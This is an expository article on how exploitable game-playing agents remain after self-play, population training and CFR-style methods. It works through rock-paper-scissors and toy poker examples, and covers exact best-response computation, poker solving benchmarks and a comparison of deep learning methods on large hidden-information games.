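# How exploitable game-playing agents remain after population training and self-play at scale

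## What exploitability is and how agents are trained to reduce it

Exploitability is a game theory measure of how much a player would lose on average against the opponent best able to beat it. Researchers who build game-playing programs report it alongside match results because a program can win every match it plays and still have a weakness that another opponent could exploit. If an agent's exploitability is zero, no opponent can do better than break even against it on average, provided the two sides take each seat equally often. Training methods aim for zero exploitability but usually don't reach it.

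### The measure

The definition of exploitability applies most cleanly to two-player zero-sum games, such as chess, Go and two-player poker, in which one side's gain is the other side's loss. A policy, or strategy, is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation a player can be in. In poker, a player cannot see the opponent's cards, so many states of the game look the same to that player. An information set is a group of states that the player to move cannot tell apart, and a policy has to use the same probabilities in all of them. In chess and Go, both players can see the full state of the game, so each information set contains only one state.

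A best response is a policy that scores as high as possible against an opponent's fixed policy. Finding one is an ordinary optimization problem. Two policies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by changing only their own policy. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy also guarantees at least a fixed average payoff, called the value of the game, whatever the opponent does.

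Most pairs of policies are not in equilibrium, and NashConv measures how far off they are. It is the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response. Write $u(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ for the average payoff to player 1 when the players use policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$; player 2 receives the negative of it. Player 1 could gain $\max_{\pi_1'}u(\pi_1',\pi_2)-u(\pi_1,\pi_2)$, and player 2 could gain $u(\pi_1,\pi_2)-\min_{\pi_2'}u(\pi_1,\pi_2')$. The middle terms cancel when the two are added:

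$$\mathrm{NashConv}(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\max_{\pi_1'}u(\pi_1',\pi_2)-\min_{\pi_2'}u(\pi_1,\pi_2')$$

$$\mathrm{exploitability}(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{NashConv}(\pi_1,\pi_2)$$

Computing exploitability therefore takes only two best responses and doesn't require knowing the equilibrium or the value of the game. Because of the division by two, exploitability is what a worst-case opponent wins per game when it plays half its games in each seat, as Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*. It is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium.

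Exploitability in rock-paper-scissors can be calculated by hand. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and an agent plays rock with probability 0.4, paper with 0.3 and scissors with 0.3. An opponent who always plays paper wins the 40% of games in which the agent plays rock, loses the 30% in which it plays scissors, and ties the rest, for an average score of 0.1 per game. Always playing rock averages 0, and always playing scissors averages −0.1. No mixture of the three actions can score higher than the best single action, so always playing paper is a best response. If both sides use the 0.4/0.3/0.3 policy, each could gain 0.1 by switching to paper, so NashConv is 0.2 and exploitability is 0.1. Exploitability is 1, the maximum, if both sides always play rock, and 0 if both play each action a third of the time.

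The same agent breaks even against the equilibrium policy, as every policy does in this game, so even a long match against a perfect player would not reveal its bias. The same problem occurs on a larger scale in poker. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) note in *Approximate Exploitability* that a simple local search can exploit a surprising number of past winners of the Annual Computer Poker Competition.

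Papers differ by a factor of two in what they call exploitability. Rudolph and colleagues divide the sum by two. Timbers and colleagues divide it by the number of players, which is equivalent in two-player games, and so do Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*. But Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, use the word for the undivided sum, and Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, still write that the sum "corresponds to exploitability" in two-player games. The agents in the example would score 0.1 if the sum is divided and 0.2 if it is not.

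Another convention measures a single policy instead of a pair. Brown and Sandholm (2018), in *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization*, define exploitability as how much worse a policy does against a best response than an equilibrium policy would. By that definition, the biased agent's exploitability is 0.1 regardless of its opponent. Under the pair definition, matching it with an equilibrium player lowers the figure to 0.05, because only one of the two players can be exploited. It is therefore worth checking each paper's formula before comparing numbers.

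### How agents are trained

Self-play is the simplest method. The agent plays against its latest copy, a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to win more often, and the adjusted version becomes the next opponent. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that this method assumes an agent that beats its predecessor also beats all the earlier versions. The assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors. If the first agent always plays rock, the version that beats it always plays paper, the next always plays scissors, and the one after that always plays rock again. Every version beats the one before, but exploitability stays at 1 throughout the cycle.

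Taking smaller steps does not stop the cycling. If a policy plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, it gains by shifting toward paper. Once paper is common, it gains by shifting toward scissors, and so it circles the equilibrium without reaching it. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, note that the plain gradient version of this process cycles or diverges for any positive step size. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, reports that self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games of perfect information, such as chess and Go, but can cycle in games like poker. As a precaution, developers often include earlier versions of the agent among its training opponents. OpenAI Five, OpenAI's system for the team video game Dota 2, played 80% of its training games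 against its latest version and 20% against earlier ones, according to Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

In fictitious play, the agent computes a best response each round to the average of all its previous policies, then adds that response to the record. To play the average, it picks one past policy at random before the game and uses it throughout. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that starts with rock adds paper, then adds paper again because paper is still the best response to an even mix of rock and paper. It adds scissors only when paper dominates the record. The newest policy keeps changing, but the average approaches one third for each move, and in any finite two-player zero-sum game the exploitability of the average goes to zero. However, Rudolph and colleagues point out that fictitious play can need many rounds, and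 that with a neural network each round means solving an entire reinforcement learning problem.

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues built on an older algorithm called double oracle, is a more careful way to choose opponents. It keeps a population of policies, plays them against one another and records their average payoffs in a table. The table defines a small game in which each move is a choice of policy. PSRO computes an equilibrium of this game, trains a best response to that mixture of policies, adds the new policy to the population and repeats. In rock-paper-scissors, if the population starts with only rock, the first policy added is paper. Paper beats rock, so the equilibrium of the two-policy game is pure paper, and the next policy added is scissors. With all three present, the equilibrium plays each a third of the time, and no new policy can beat that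 mixture on average.

With exact best responses, the procedure must end at a Nash equilibrium in any finite two-player zero-sum game, because it eventually runs out of policies to add. Lanctot and colleagues use rock-paper-scissors to show that it may have to add every strategy in the game first. Exploitability also need not fall along the way. In their example, it is 1 with one or two policies and 0 with three. In a large game, the best responses come from reinforcement learning and are only approximate, so the procedure may not end at an equilibrium. Lanctot and colleagues also observe that several other methods are PSRO with a different choice of mixture. Putting all the weight on the latest opponent gives repeated best response, which cycles as above, and spreading it evenly over all past opponents gives fictitious play.

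League training is similar but looser and much larger in scale. DeepMind used it in 2019 to train AlphaStar, its agent for the strategy game StarCraft II. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes a league of three kinds of player. Main agents, which are meant for use, train partly against themselves and partly against past players, with more games against the opponents that beat them more often. Main exploiters play only against the current main agents, to find their flaws. League exploiters look for weaknesses shared by the whole league. Both kinds of exploiter are periodically reset to their starting parameters so that they keep trying new strategies. The league produced almost 900 players in 44 days.

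The convergence guarantee for fictitious play applies to a uniform mixture of past policies. It does not automatically carry over to a league, which uses a different mixture and approximate responses. A league's robustness depends on how good its exploiters are. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023) reports exploiters that pursue set goals and are much better than AlphaStar's at spotting weaknesses.

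Counterfactual regret minimization, or CFR, which Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues (2007), in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, introduced, needs no best responses during training. It works with regret: how much more a player would have won with a given action than with the policy it actually used. Suppose a player throws scissors against rock and scores −1. Rock would have scored 0 and paper 1, so its regret is 1 for rock, 2 for paper and 0 for scissors. A rule called regret matching then sets the next policy in proportion to the positive regrets, here a third rock and two thirds paper. A game like poker has far too many complete policies for a player to keep a regret for each one, so CFR keeps a running total $R^t(I,a)$ for every action $a$ at every information set $I$, and applies the rule at each set separately:

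$$\pi^{t+1}(I,a)=\frac{\max(R^t(I,a),0)}{\sum_{a'}\max(R^t(I,a'),0)}$$

When no regret is positive, the player can choose evenly among its actions. CFR weights the payoffs at an information set by the probability that chance and the opponent would lead the game there, leaving out the player's own probability of playing toward it. The word "counterfactual" refers to this weighting, which lets the player learn about information sets it rarely reaches.

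As in fictitious play, CFR's average policy over iterations approaches equilibrium, though its policy at any single iteration may keep changing. CFR also comes with a numerical guarantee. *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Gibson, 2013) restates the standard theorem that if each player's average regret is at most ε, the average policies form a 2ε-Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain more than 2ε by switching. The original algorithm is hard to use on large games because it passes over the full game tree at every iteration. Versions with neural networks sample games instead, and Rudolph and colleagues describe very noisy feedback in the most direct of these.

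Regularized policy gradients return to ordinary self-play and damp the cycling. A policy gradient method nudges a network toward actions that scored well. Magnetic mirror descent, the algorithm of Sokota and colleagues, adds two penalties:

$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\,q_t(a)-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)-\tfrac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t)$$

Here $q_t(a)$ is the estimated payoff of action $a$ against the current opponent, and KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The last term keeps each step small. The middle term pulls the policy toward a fixed reference policy $\rho$, called the magnet, with strength $\alpha$, which makes the policy spiral inward instead of circling. The latest policy itself converges, so there is no need to extract an average policy.

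With a uniform magnet, training converges to a quantal response equilibrium, in which players favor better actions but keep some randomness even when it lowers their expected payoff. This does no harm in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, because the uniform policy is the Nash equilibrium. *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) uses a variant in one experiment where every result that involves paper counts double. The Nash equilibrium is then 0.4 rock, 0.2 paper and 0.4 scissors, and a uniform magnet keeps the agent from reaching it however long training runs. A smaller $\alpha$ brings the limit closer to the Nash equilibrium, but the convergence proof then requires smaller steps.

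Regularized Nash dynamics, or R-NaD, avoids this by changing the reference policy. It subtracts the penalty from the payoffs, lets the policy settle, makes the settled policy the new reference and repeats. As Holeček and Lisý summarize, R-NaD provably converges to a Nash equilibrium, while magnetic mirror descent with a fixed magnet is guaranteed to converge only to the quantal response equilibrium, so its exploitability stays above zero. As with the other methods, these results describe idealized updates, which a neural network trained on sampled games for a finite time only approximates.

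### More than two players, and teams

These guarantees all depend on the game having two sides. Suppose three players each show heads or tails, and a player who differs from the other two pays each of them 1. If everyone shows heads, nobody can gain by switching alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium with a NashConv of zero. Everyone showing tails is another. But a player from the first equilibrium who plays with two from the second loses 2 every game. No policy is safe, because whatever probabilities a player chooses, two opponents who both show its less likely side will take at least 1 per game from it on average. A Nash equilibrium only rules out gains by one player acting alone, so with three or more players it does not guarantee a player any protection against the others' combined choices.

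The training algorithms also have weaker guarantees outside two-player zero-sum games. Muller and colleagues (2019) observe in *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* that the guarantees for PSRO with a Nash mixture do not hold there. Regret minimization has some guarantee in any game, but Gibson notes that even a stronger form of it yields only a correlated equilibrium, in which a shared signal may coordinate the players' choices.

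Dota 2 has ten players and still fits the two-sided picture fairly well, because they form two teams of five and only one team can win. In OpenAI Five, identical copies of one network controlled the five heroes on a team, and each copy received nearly the same observations. Berner and colleagues made the rewards zero-sum by subtracting the enemy team's average from each hero's reward. They also blended each hero's own reward $\rho_i$ with the team average $\bar\rho$:

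$$r_i=(1-\tau)\,\rho_i+\tau\,\bar\rho$$

The parameter $\tau$, called "team spirit", sets how much the heroes share their rewards. At $\tau = 0$ each hero receives only its own reward, and at $\tau = 1$ all five share rewards equally. Lower values made early training less noisy, but the final goal was to optimize for $\tau = 1$, where the heroes have the same interest and the team can reasonably be treated as a single player. Its worst-case opponent is then a whole coordinated team, which is much harder to find than a single skilled hero.

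### Exact values and bounds

Whether an agent's exploitability can be computed exactly depends on the size of the game. The exact figure requires a best response, and the conventional way to compute one is to traverse the full game tree (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011, *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*). This is easy for toy versions of poker. Timbers and colleagues call it barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has fixed bet sizes and roughly $10^{14}$ decision points. The no-limit game has around $10^{160}$ and Go about $10^{170}$, too many for an exact computation.

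For games of that size, one can attack the agent and measure how much the attacker wins. The attacker may be a search procedure or an exploiter, which is an opponent trained only to beat this agent. The attacker's average winnings over both seats are a lower bound on exploitability, since the best response would win at least as much. A proof that no opponent could win more than a certain amount gives an upper bound, and CFR's regret theorem is one source of such proofs.

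A successful attack proves that an agent has a weakness, but a failed attack is little evidence that it has none. An attacker who tries only rock and scissors against the 0.4/0.3/0.3 agent makes no profit on average and might conclude that the agent is sound. Now suppose we know only that each of the agent's three probabilities lies between 0.25 and 0.45. Always playing paper earns the probability of rock minus the probability of scissors, and the other two actions also earn a difference between two of the probabilities, so no opponent can win more than 0.2 on average. Together, the failed attack and this proof place the agent's exploitability between 0 and 0.2. The true value is 0.1, and narrowing the range takes a better attack, a tighter proof or both.

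## Computing exploitability exactly and reading the number

In a small enough game, a computer can find the exact best response, so bounds are unnecessary. Hidden information makes this harder because a best response has to play the same way in every state of an information set. An algorithm therefore can't just pick the best action in each state.

Johanson and colleagues describe the standard method, which fixes one player's policy and computes the other player's best response in two passes. The forward pass weights every state by its reach probability, which is the product of the probabilities of the chance events and the fixed player's actions that lead to it. As in CFR, the responding player's actions don't count toward the weight.

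The backward pass starts from the end of the game. At each of the responder's information sets, it adds up the weighted payoffs of each action over all the states in the set and keeps the action with the largest total. By then it has already settled every later decision. If $w(z)$ is the weight of an ending $z$ and $u(z)$ is the responder's payoff there, the value of an information set $I$ is

$$V(I)=\max_a\Big[\sum_{z}w(z)\,u(z)+\sum_{I'}V(I')\Big]$$

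The first sum covers the endings that can follow action $a$ before the responder acts again, and the second covers the information sets where the responder might act next. The weights at $I$ do not need to add up to one, because dividing them by their total would not change which action is best.

The method relies on perfect recall. *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em*, by Tammelin, Burch and colleagues, describes this as a player not forgetting its own actions or anything it saw before taking them. Without it, the best action at one information set could depend on the player's own choices elsewhere, and working backwards would not be enough.

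### A one-bet poker game

In a poker game with one card and one bet, both players ante 1. Player 1 gets a card, High or Low with equal chance, and player 2 gets none. Player 1 looks at the card and either checks or bets 1. After a check, player 1 wins 1 with High and loses 1 with Low. After a bet, player 2 either folds and loses its ante or calls. After a call, player 1 wins 2 with High and loses 2 with Low.

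Suppose player 1 always bets with High and bluffs with Low half the time, and player 2 calls half of all bets. Player 2 has only one decision, what to do when facing a bet, and its information set contains two states:

| State | Weight | Player 2's payoff if it calls | Player 2's payoff if it folds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 bet with High | 0.5 | −2 | −1 |
| Player 1 bet with Low | 0.25 | 2 | −1 |
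| Weighted total | | −0.5 | −0.75 |

Calling is better. With the remaining probability of 0.25, player 1 checks with Low and player 2 wins 1. Player 2's best response therefore averages −0.5 + 0.25 = −0.25, so player 1 averages 0.25.

Against an opponent who calls half the time, player 1 averages 1.5 by betting with High and 1 by checking. With Low, it averages −0.5 by betting and −1 by checking. Its best response is therefore to bet every time, which averages 0.5. NashConv is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, and exploitability is half that, 0.125.

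An algorithm that chose separately in each state would have player 2 fold to High and call Low, for an average of 0.25. NashConv would then be 0.75, three times the true figure, because player 2 would be acting as if it could see the card.

To find the equilibrium, let player 1 bluff with a fraction $b$ of its Low cards. When player 2 faces a bet, its weighted loss is $1-b$ if it calls and $(1+b)/2$ if it folds, and these are equal at $b=1/3$. If player 2 calls a fraction $c$ of bets, a bluff earns $1-3c$ on average and checking earns −1, so the two are equal at $c=2/3$. These two policies form the equilibrium, and the value of the game is 1/3 for player 1.

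The two best responses put bounds on the game's value even without solving the game. Player 1's original policy guarantees at least 0.25, and player 2's never gives up more than 0.5, so the value lies between the two. NashConv is the width of that interval. Knowing that the value is 1/3 also lets us tell which policy is worse. Player 1's policy guarantees 1/12 less than the value, while player 2's can lose 1/6 more. These shortfalls add up to the NashConv of 1/4, but a reader given only that total could not tell that player 2's shortfall is twice as large.

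### Making the calculation fast enough

The two passes visit each state of the game once, which is still too slow for real poker. Johanson and colleagues count $9.17\times10^{17}$ states in two-player limit Texas hold'em and estimate that a computer examining three billion of them per second would need ten years. Their accelerated best response algorithm, published in 2011, computes the same answer in about a day by combining four shortcuts.

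The most important shortcut is to walk through the game's public states instead of its full states. A public state includes what an onlooker would see, such as the bets and the cards on the table, but not the players' private cards. The fixed player can't see which hand the responder holds, so it plays the same way against all of them. The algorithm can therefore look up the fixed player's probabilities once and reuse them for all of the responder's possible hands, up to 1,326. It passes forward a list of weights, one for each hand the fixed player might hold, and returns a list of values, one for each of the responder's hands. Johanson and colleagues estimate that this shortcut alone made the calculation about 110 times faster.

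Another shortcut applies at the showdown, when the players compare hands. Each player could hold any of 1,081 hands by then, so comparing every pair would take over a million steps. But the payoff depends only on which hand is stronger, so the program can sort the hands by strength and move up the list, keeping running totals of the weight on the opponent's weaker and stronger hands. It then corrects for hands that share a card, since both players can't hold the same one. This made the evaluation 7.7 times faster without changing the result.

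The third shortcut uses the symmetry between suits, which makes the tree of public states 21.5 times smaller than in the full game. It is valid only if the policy being tested plays equivalent hands identically. Finally, the game splits into 24,570 independent parts after the first round of betting. Each part takes about four and a half minutes to compute, so one processor would need 76 days for all of them, and 72 processors can finish in just over a day.

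Each iteration of CFR consists of the same kind of forward and backward pass, so CFR benefits from similar engineering. *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2026) divides an iteration into seven stages, spreads them across CPU threads and a GPU, and gets the same numbers as a serial version.

The sequence form is a more general way to save memory. Like CFR, it avoids listing complete policies. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) reports that Leduc hold'em, a toy poker game with six cards, has more than $10^{86}$ deterministic policies. For each action at each information set, the sequence form stores only the product of the player's own probabilities up to and including that action. If $x$ and $y$ are the two players' lists of these products, player 1's average payoff is $x^{\top}Ay$, where the matrix $A$ holds the payoffs multiplied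 by the chance probabilities.

In the one-bet game, multiplying $A$ by player 2's list gives 0.75 for betting High, 0.5 for checking High, −0.25 for betting Low and −0.5 for checking Low. These are the averages from before, halved because each card comes up half the time. Taking the larger number for each card gives 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, the value of player 1's best response. In a longer game, the algorithm makes these choices starting with the last decisions and working back to the first.

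Rudolph and colleagues use this method in exp-a-spiel, a library that computes exact exploitability for five games: a version of Liar's Dice, and four versions of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. The games have 6 to 27 million information sets, and the four board games have 19 to 29 billion states each. The sequence form is roughly a thousand times more compact than the game trees, but the matrix $A$ would still take too much memory, so the library generates its entries as needed. It also plays out the board games' 81 possible pairs of opening moves on separate threads.

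The whole calculation takes under two minutes on ordinary hardware. OpenSpiel, the standard library for this research, ran out of memory on all five games with 256 GB available. On a smaller version of Liar's Dice that both could handle, OpenSpiel took 527 seconds to compute a best response and exp-a-spiel took 0.45 seconds. This speed lets researchers check thousands of trained networks instead of a few.

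### How small is small enough

Poker researchers measure exploitability in thousandths of a big blind per game (mbb/g), where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. Simple strategies give a sense of scale. A player who always folds loses half a big blind in one seat and a whole one in the other, so its exploitability is the average, 750 mbb/g. Johanson and colleagues calculated 1,163 mbb/g for a player who always calls and 3,698 for one who always raises. They also cite a rule of thumb among professionals that a strong player should aim to win at least 50 mbb/g.

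To call a game solved, researchers had to decide how close to zero a policy's exploitability must be. The University of Alberta team behind Cepheus, a program for two-player limit hold'em, based its threshold on what a person could detect in a lifetime. Someone who played a perfect best response to the program for 12 hours a day at 200 hands an hour, every day for 70 years, would play about 61 million hands.

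The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, and the standard deviation of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of hands. An average result falls more than 1.64 standard deviations below its expected value one time in twenty. Johanson (2016), in *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies*, prints the resulting calculation:

$$1.64\times\frac{5}{\sqrt{200\times12\times365\times70}}\approx0.00105\text{ big blinds}$$

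This threshold is about 1 mbb/g. If a program's exploitability is below that, even an opponent who plays a perfect best response for a lifetime has at least a one-in-twenty chance of finishing behind. Cepheus reached 0.986 mbb/g after a very large computation, and Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially weakly solved." "Weakly" means that the solution covers play from the start of the game, not from every position a player could reach. Their two best responses show that the game's value is between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/g in the dealer's favor. As in the one-bet game, the width of the interval is the NashConv, twice the exploitability.

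The threshold is based on what one person could detect. Cepheus's worst-case opponent would expect to finish that lifetime about 60,000 big blinds ahead, but luck could move the total by tens of thousands either way, so the result would not be conclusive. A computer playing a hundred times as many hands could detect an exploitability of about 0.1 mbb/g. The threshold also depends on how much luck the game involves, so 1 mbb/g does not apply as a standard to other games.

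### What match results miss

Once Cepheus existed, Bowling and colleagues could compare older programs by how much they lose to a best response and how much they lose to this nearly perfect player. Both losses are in mbb/g. The second comes from a million pairs of games in which the players swapped seats and replayed the same cards, to reduce the effect of luck.

| Program | Year | Exploitability | Loss to Cepheus |
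|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 2007 | 298.1 | 27.4 ± 2.9 |
| Polaris 2007 | 2007 | 275.9 | 26.2 ± 3.0 |
| Hyperborean 2008 | 2008 | 266.8 | 22.5 ± 2.7 |
| Polaris 2008 | 2008 | 235.3 | 22.2 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 2010 | 135.4 | 10.8 ± 2.5 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 ± 2.4 |
| CFR-BR | 2012 | 37.1 | 9.2 ± 2.6 |
| Cepheus | 2014 | 0.986 | 0 |

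Hyperborean 2009 lost less to Cepheus than any of the earlier programs, yet it was far more exploitable than all of them. Its developers used strategy grafting, which solves a simplified version of the game in separate fragments. This allowed a more detailed model of the game and better results in ordinary matches, but it didn't guarantee low exploitability. Anyone who judged the program by its matches would have seen steady progress. In a milder example, CFR-BR was about a third as exploitable as Hyperborean 2011, but the two did about equally well against Cepheus.

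Even the losses to Cepheus are hard to measure. Bowling and colleagues calculate that an ordinary match of 100,000 games would have a margin of error of 31 mbb/g, larger than any loss in the table. The losses are also small by human standards. When visitors to a website played Cepheus, the strongest fifth of the regular players lost 87 mbb/g.

The same gap appears among programs from different developers in the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. Johanson and colleagues measured the exploitability of seven entrants. Four of them lost to the winner, Rockhopper, by 9 mbb/g or less, but their exploitability ranged from 135 to 399 mbb/g. Rockhopper's was 300. The two measures can also agree. Of the four 2012 entrants that Johanson measured, the winner, Slumbot, was also the least exploitable.

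A recent experiment shows how training for match results can make an agent more exploitable. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had a language model write and improve game-playing programs, and selected the programs by their results against opponents. They then computed the programs' exploitability, which had played no part in the selection, in three small games. With evolved methods for proposing moves and evaluating positions, exploitability was 0.91 in Leduc poker and 0.47 in Liar's Dice. Adding an evolved component that infers hidden information from the opponent's actions raised these figures to 1.21 and 0.57. The researchers attribute the increase to deception, since a worst-case opponent can choose actions that make those inferences wrong.

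Real opponents may win less from a program than its exploitability figure. The best response is computed from the program's exact probabilities in every situation, and Johanson and colleagues think an opponent who doesn't know those probabilities would be unlikely to do as well. Polaris narrowly beat human professionals in 2008, although one of its policies was exploitable for 235 mbb/g. That figure is for a single fixed policy, and Polaris switched among five during its matches.

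If an opponent did find a best response, though, it would have a 95% chance of being ahead of Hyperborean 2010 after about 3,700 hands, or 18 hours at 200 hands an hour. Reaching the same chance against Hyperborean 2009 would take about 350 hands, or less than two hours. These estimates use the same formula as before and assume the same standard deviation.

A policy with zero exploitability can still make mistakes, such as folding the strongest possible hand after a bet that no sensible opponent would make. As long as the mistake isn't large enough to make that bet worthwhile, a best response never makes the bet, so the mistake doesn't add to exploitability. Johanson calls these "unexploitable errors" and has seen them in practice, particularly in programs for no-limit hold'em. The program loses nothing through these errors against a perfect opponent, but it wins less than it should from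 a weaker player who makes the bad bet.

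## How low deep learning methods get in games that can be checked exactly

Deep learning methods store a policy in a neural network instead of a table, so they can train on games too large to traverse. But nobody can compute a best response in the games where a network is most necessary. For years, researchers either measured exploitability in very small games or compared agents by match results, which can be misleading.

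### Why small benchmarks mislead

Leduc hold'em, the usual small benchmark, has 936 information sets and 9,457 states. The largest game that Rudolph and colleagues list from earlier work with exact measurements is a version of Liar's Dice with 24,576 information sets. One early method, exploitability descent, used the measurement for training. At each step it computed a best response to the current policy and adjusted the policy to do better against it, which is practical only in games where best responses take little compute.

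A training run of 10 million steps visits each information set in Leduc more than 10,000 times on average. In a game with 27 million information sets, the same run has fewer steps than information sets, so the network has to play well in situations it has never seen. Rudolph and colleagues argue that success in Leduc depends on learning precise probabilities for a few recurring situations, while success in a large game depends on playing soundly across a huge number of unfamiliar ones. A method can therefore do very well in Leduc without being the best choice for a large game.

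How good an exploitability value is also depends on the game. *BluffJAX* (2026), which benchmarks learning algorithms on games with hidden information, reports that a player who picks every action at random has an exploitability of 0.4583 in Kuhn poker, an even smaller game than Leduc, and 2.3736 in Leduc. An exploitability of 0.5 is thus worse than random play in Kuhn poker but only about a fifth of the random player's value in Leduc.

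### Five larger games

The exp-a-spiel library made it possible to test deep learning methods on five much larger games. In its version of Liar's Dice, each player secretly rolls two five-sided dice. The players take turns making increasingly high claims about how many dice show a given face, until one calls the other a liar and both reveal their dice.

The other four games use a 3×3 board on which players can't see each other's moves. Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe keeps the usual goal of three in a row. In Dark Hex, the cells are hexagons and each player tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. Each game has a classical version, in which a player who chooses an occupied cell must pick another, and an "abrupt" version, in which that player loses the turn.

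| Game | States | Information sets | Value for the first player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | 236 million | 15.7 million | 0.018 |
| Dark Hex | 19.1 billion | 6.1 million | 1.000 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 29.3 billion | 27.3 million | 0.384 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 19.9 billion | 6.0 million | 0.667 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 27.1 billion | 23.3 million | 0.550 |

A win scores 1 and a loss −1, so exploitability runs from 0 to 1. Classical Dark Hex is unusual because the first player has a deterministic strategy that always wins, so only the first player's policy affects exploitability, which can reach zero without that player randomizing.

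### The policy gradient hypothesis

Rudolph and colleagues proposed the "policy gradient hypothesis", which holds that properly tuned policy gradient methods do at least as well in games with hidden information as the deep learning versions of fictitious play, double oracle and CFR. Many researchers had assumed that these games needed algorithms from those three families, because plain self-play can cycle. Rudolph and colleagues pointed out that ordinary policy gradient methods already have the main ingredients of magnetic mirror descent. For example, proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, raises the expected payoff, limits the size of each update and gives a bonus for entropy, or randomness in the policy.

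They compared seven algorithms. Three were generic policy gradient methods: magnetic mirror descent (MMD), PPO and a PPO relative called phasic policy gradient (PPG). Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) represented fictitious play. It trains one network as a best response and another to imitate the average of its past responses. The original PSRO represented double oracle. ESCHER, which avoids the noisiest step in sampling-based CFR, represented CFR. The seventh was R-NaD.

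For each algorithm in each game, the researchers tried 50 configurations of the training settings, with three random seeds each. They chose most settings by multiplying the default value by a random power of two between 1/8 and 8. Every run lasted 10 million steps and used the same network shape. They then retrained the five best configurations with ten new seeds each, because the best result among 50 configurations is usually partly luck, which new seeds won't repeat.

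The two rounds consisted of 5,250 and 1,750 runs and together used over 345,000 CPU hours. The researchers expected the policy gradient methods to win, so they asked readers to scrutinize how they had tuned the other methods and published the settings and results of every run.

### What the comparison found

The three generic policy gradient methods had the lowest exploitability and were about equal. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game, and PSRO in most. However, PSRO found exact equilibria in classical Dark Hex on some seeds, perhaps because a single deterministic strategy is enough there.

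Rudolph and colleagues show the final exploitabilities as box plots, without a table of values by method. However, they also matched a well-performing policy from each method against the others and calculated the average results exactly. Each policy's heaviest loss is a lower bound on its exploitability:

| Method | Liar's Dice | Dark Hex | Abrupt Dark Hex | Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe |
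|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| PPO | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| PPG | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| NFSP | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| ESCHER | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| PSRO | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.28 |

The table leaves out R-NaD. PSRO's loss of 0.49 in Liar's Dice means it lost about three games in four. The zeros for MMD mean only that none of the other five methods beat it, and a best response might still win a lot against it.

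The policy gradient methods also generally won more from PSRO than a near-equilibrium policy did. Rudolph and colleagues suggest that the entropy bonus pushes these methods toward equilibria that respond well to an opponent's mistakes. If so, they make fewer of the "unexploitable errors" that Johanson saw in poker programs.

The entropy bonus may also explain why PPO had looked weak in earlier papers. In these games, policy gradient methods did best on average when the weight on the bonus was between 0.05 and 0.2. The defaults for PPO in seven popular software libraries range from 0 to 0.01, values that suit single-agent tasks. Changing the weight had a drastic effect on exploitability, so a researcher who kept the default could easily have blamed self-play for poor results that came from the setting.

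### How far the result reaches

Rudolph and colleagues don't claim to have proved the hypothesis. Four of their five games are very similar, all played on a 3×3 board with no chance and with only the opponent's moves hidden. Even among these four, the ranking of the methods varies.

They also tested only one algorithm from each of the three rival families, although there are dozens of variants, especially of PSRO. The settings may also have made PSRO perform worse. Each new best response trained for 1,000 games by default, and the search covered only 125 to 8,000. A few thousand games may be too few to train a good best response from scratch.

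The third limit is the length of training. In preliminary experiments, exploitability kept falling after 10 million steps for all the algorithms. The results therefore compare the methods after a fixed amount of training, and a slower method could catch up with more.

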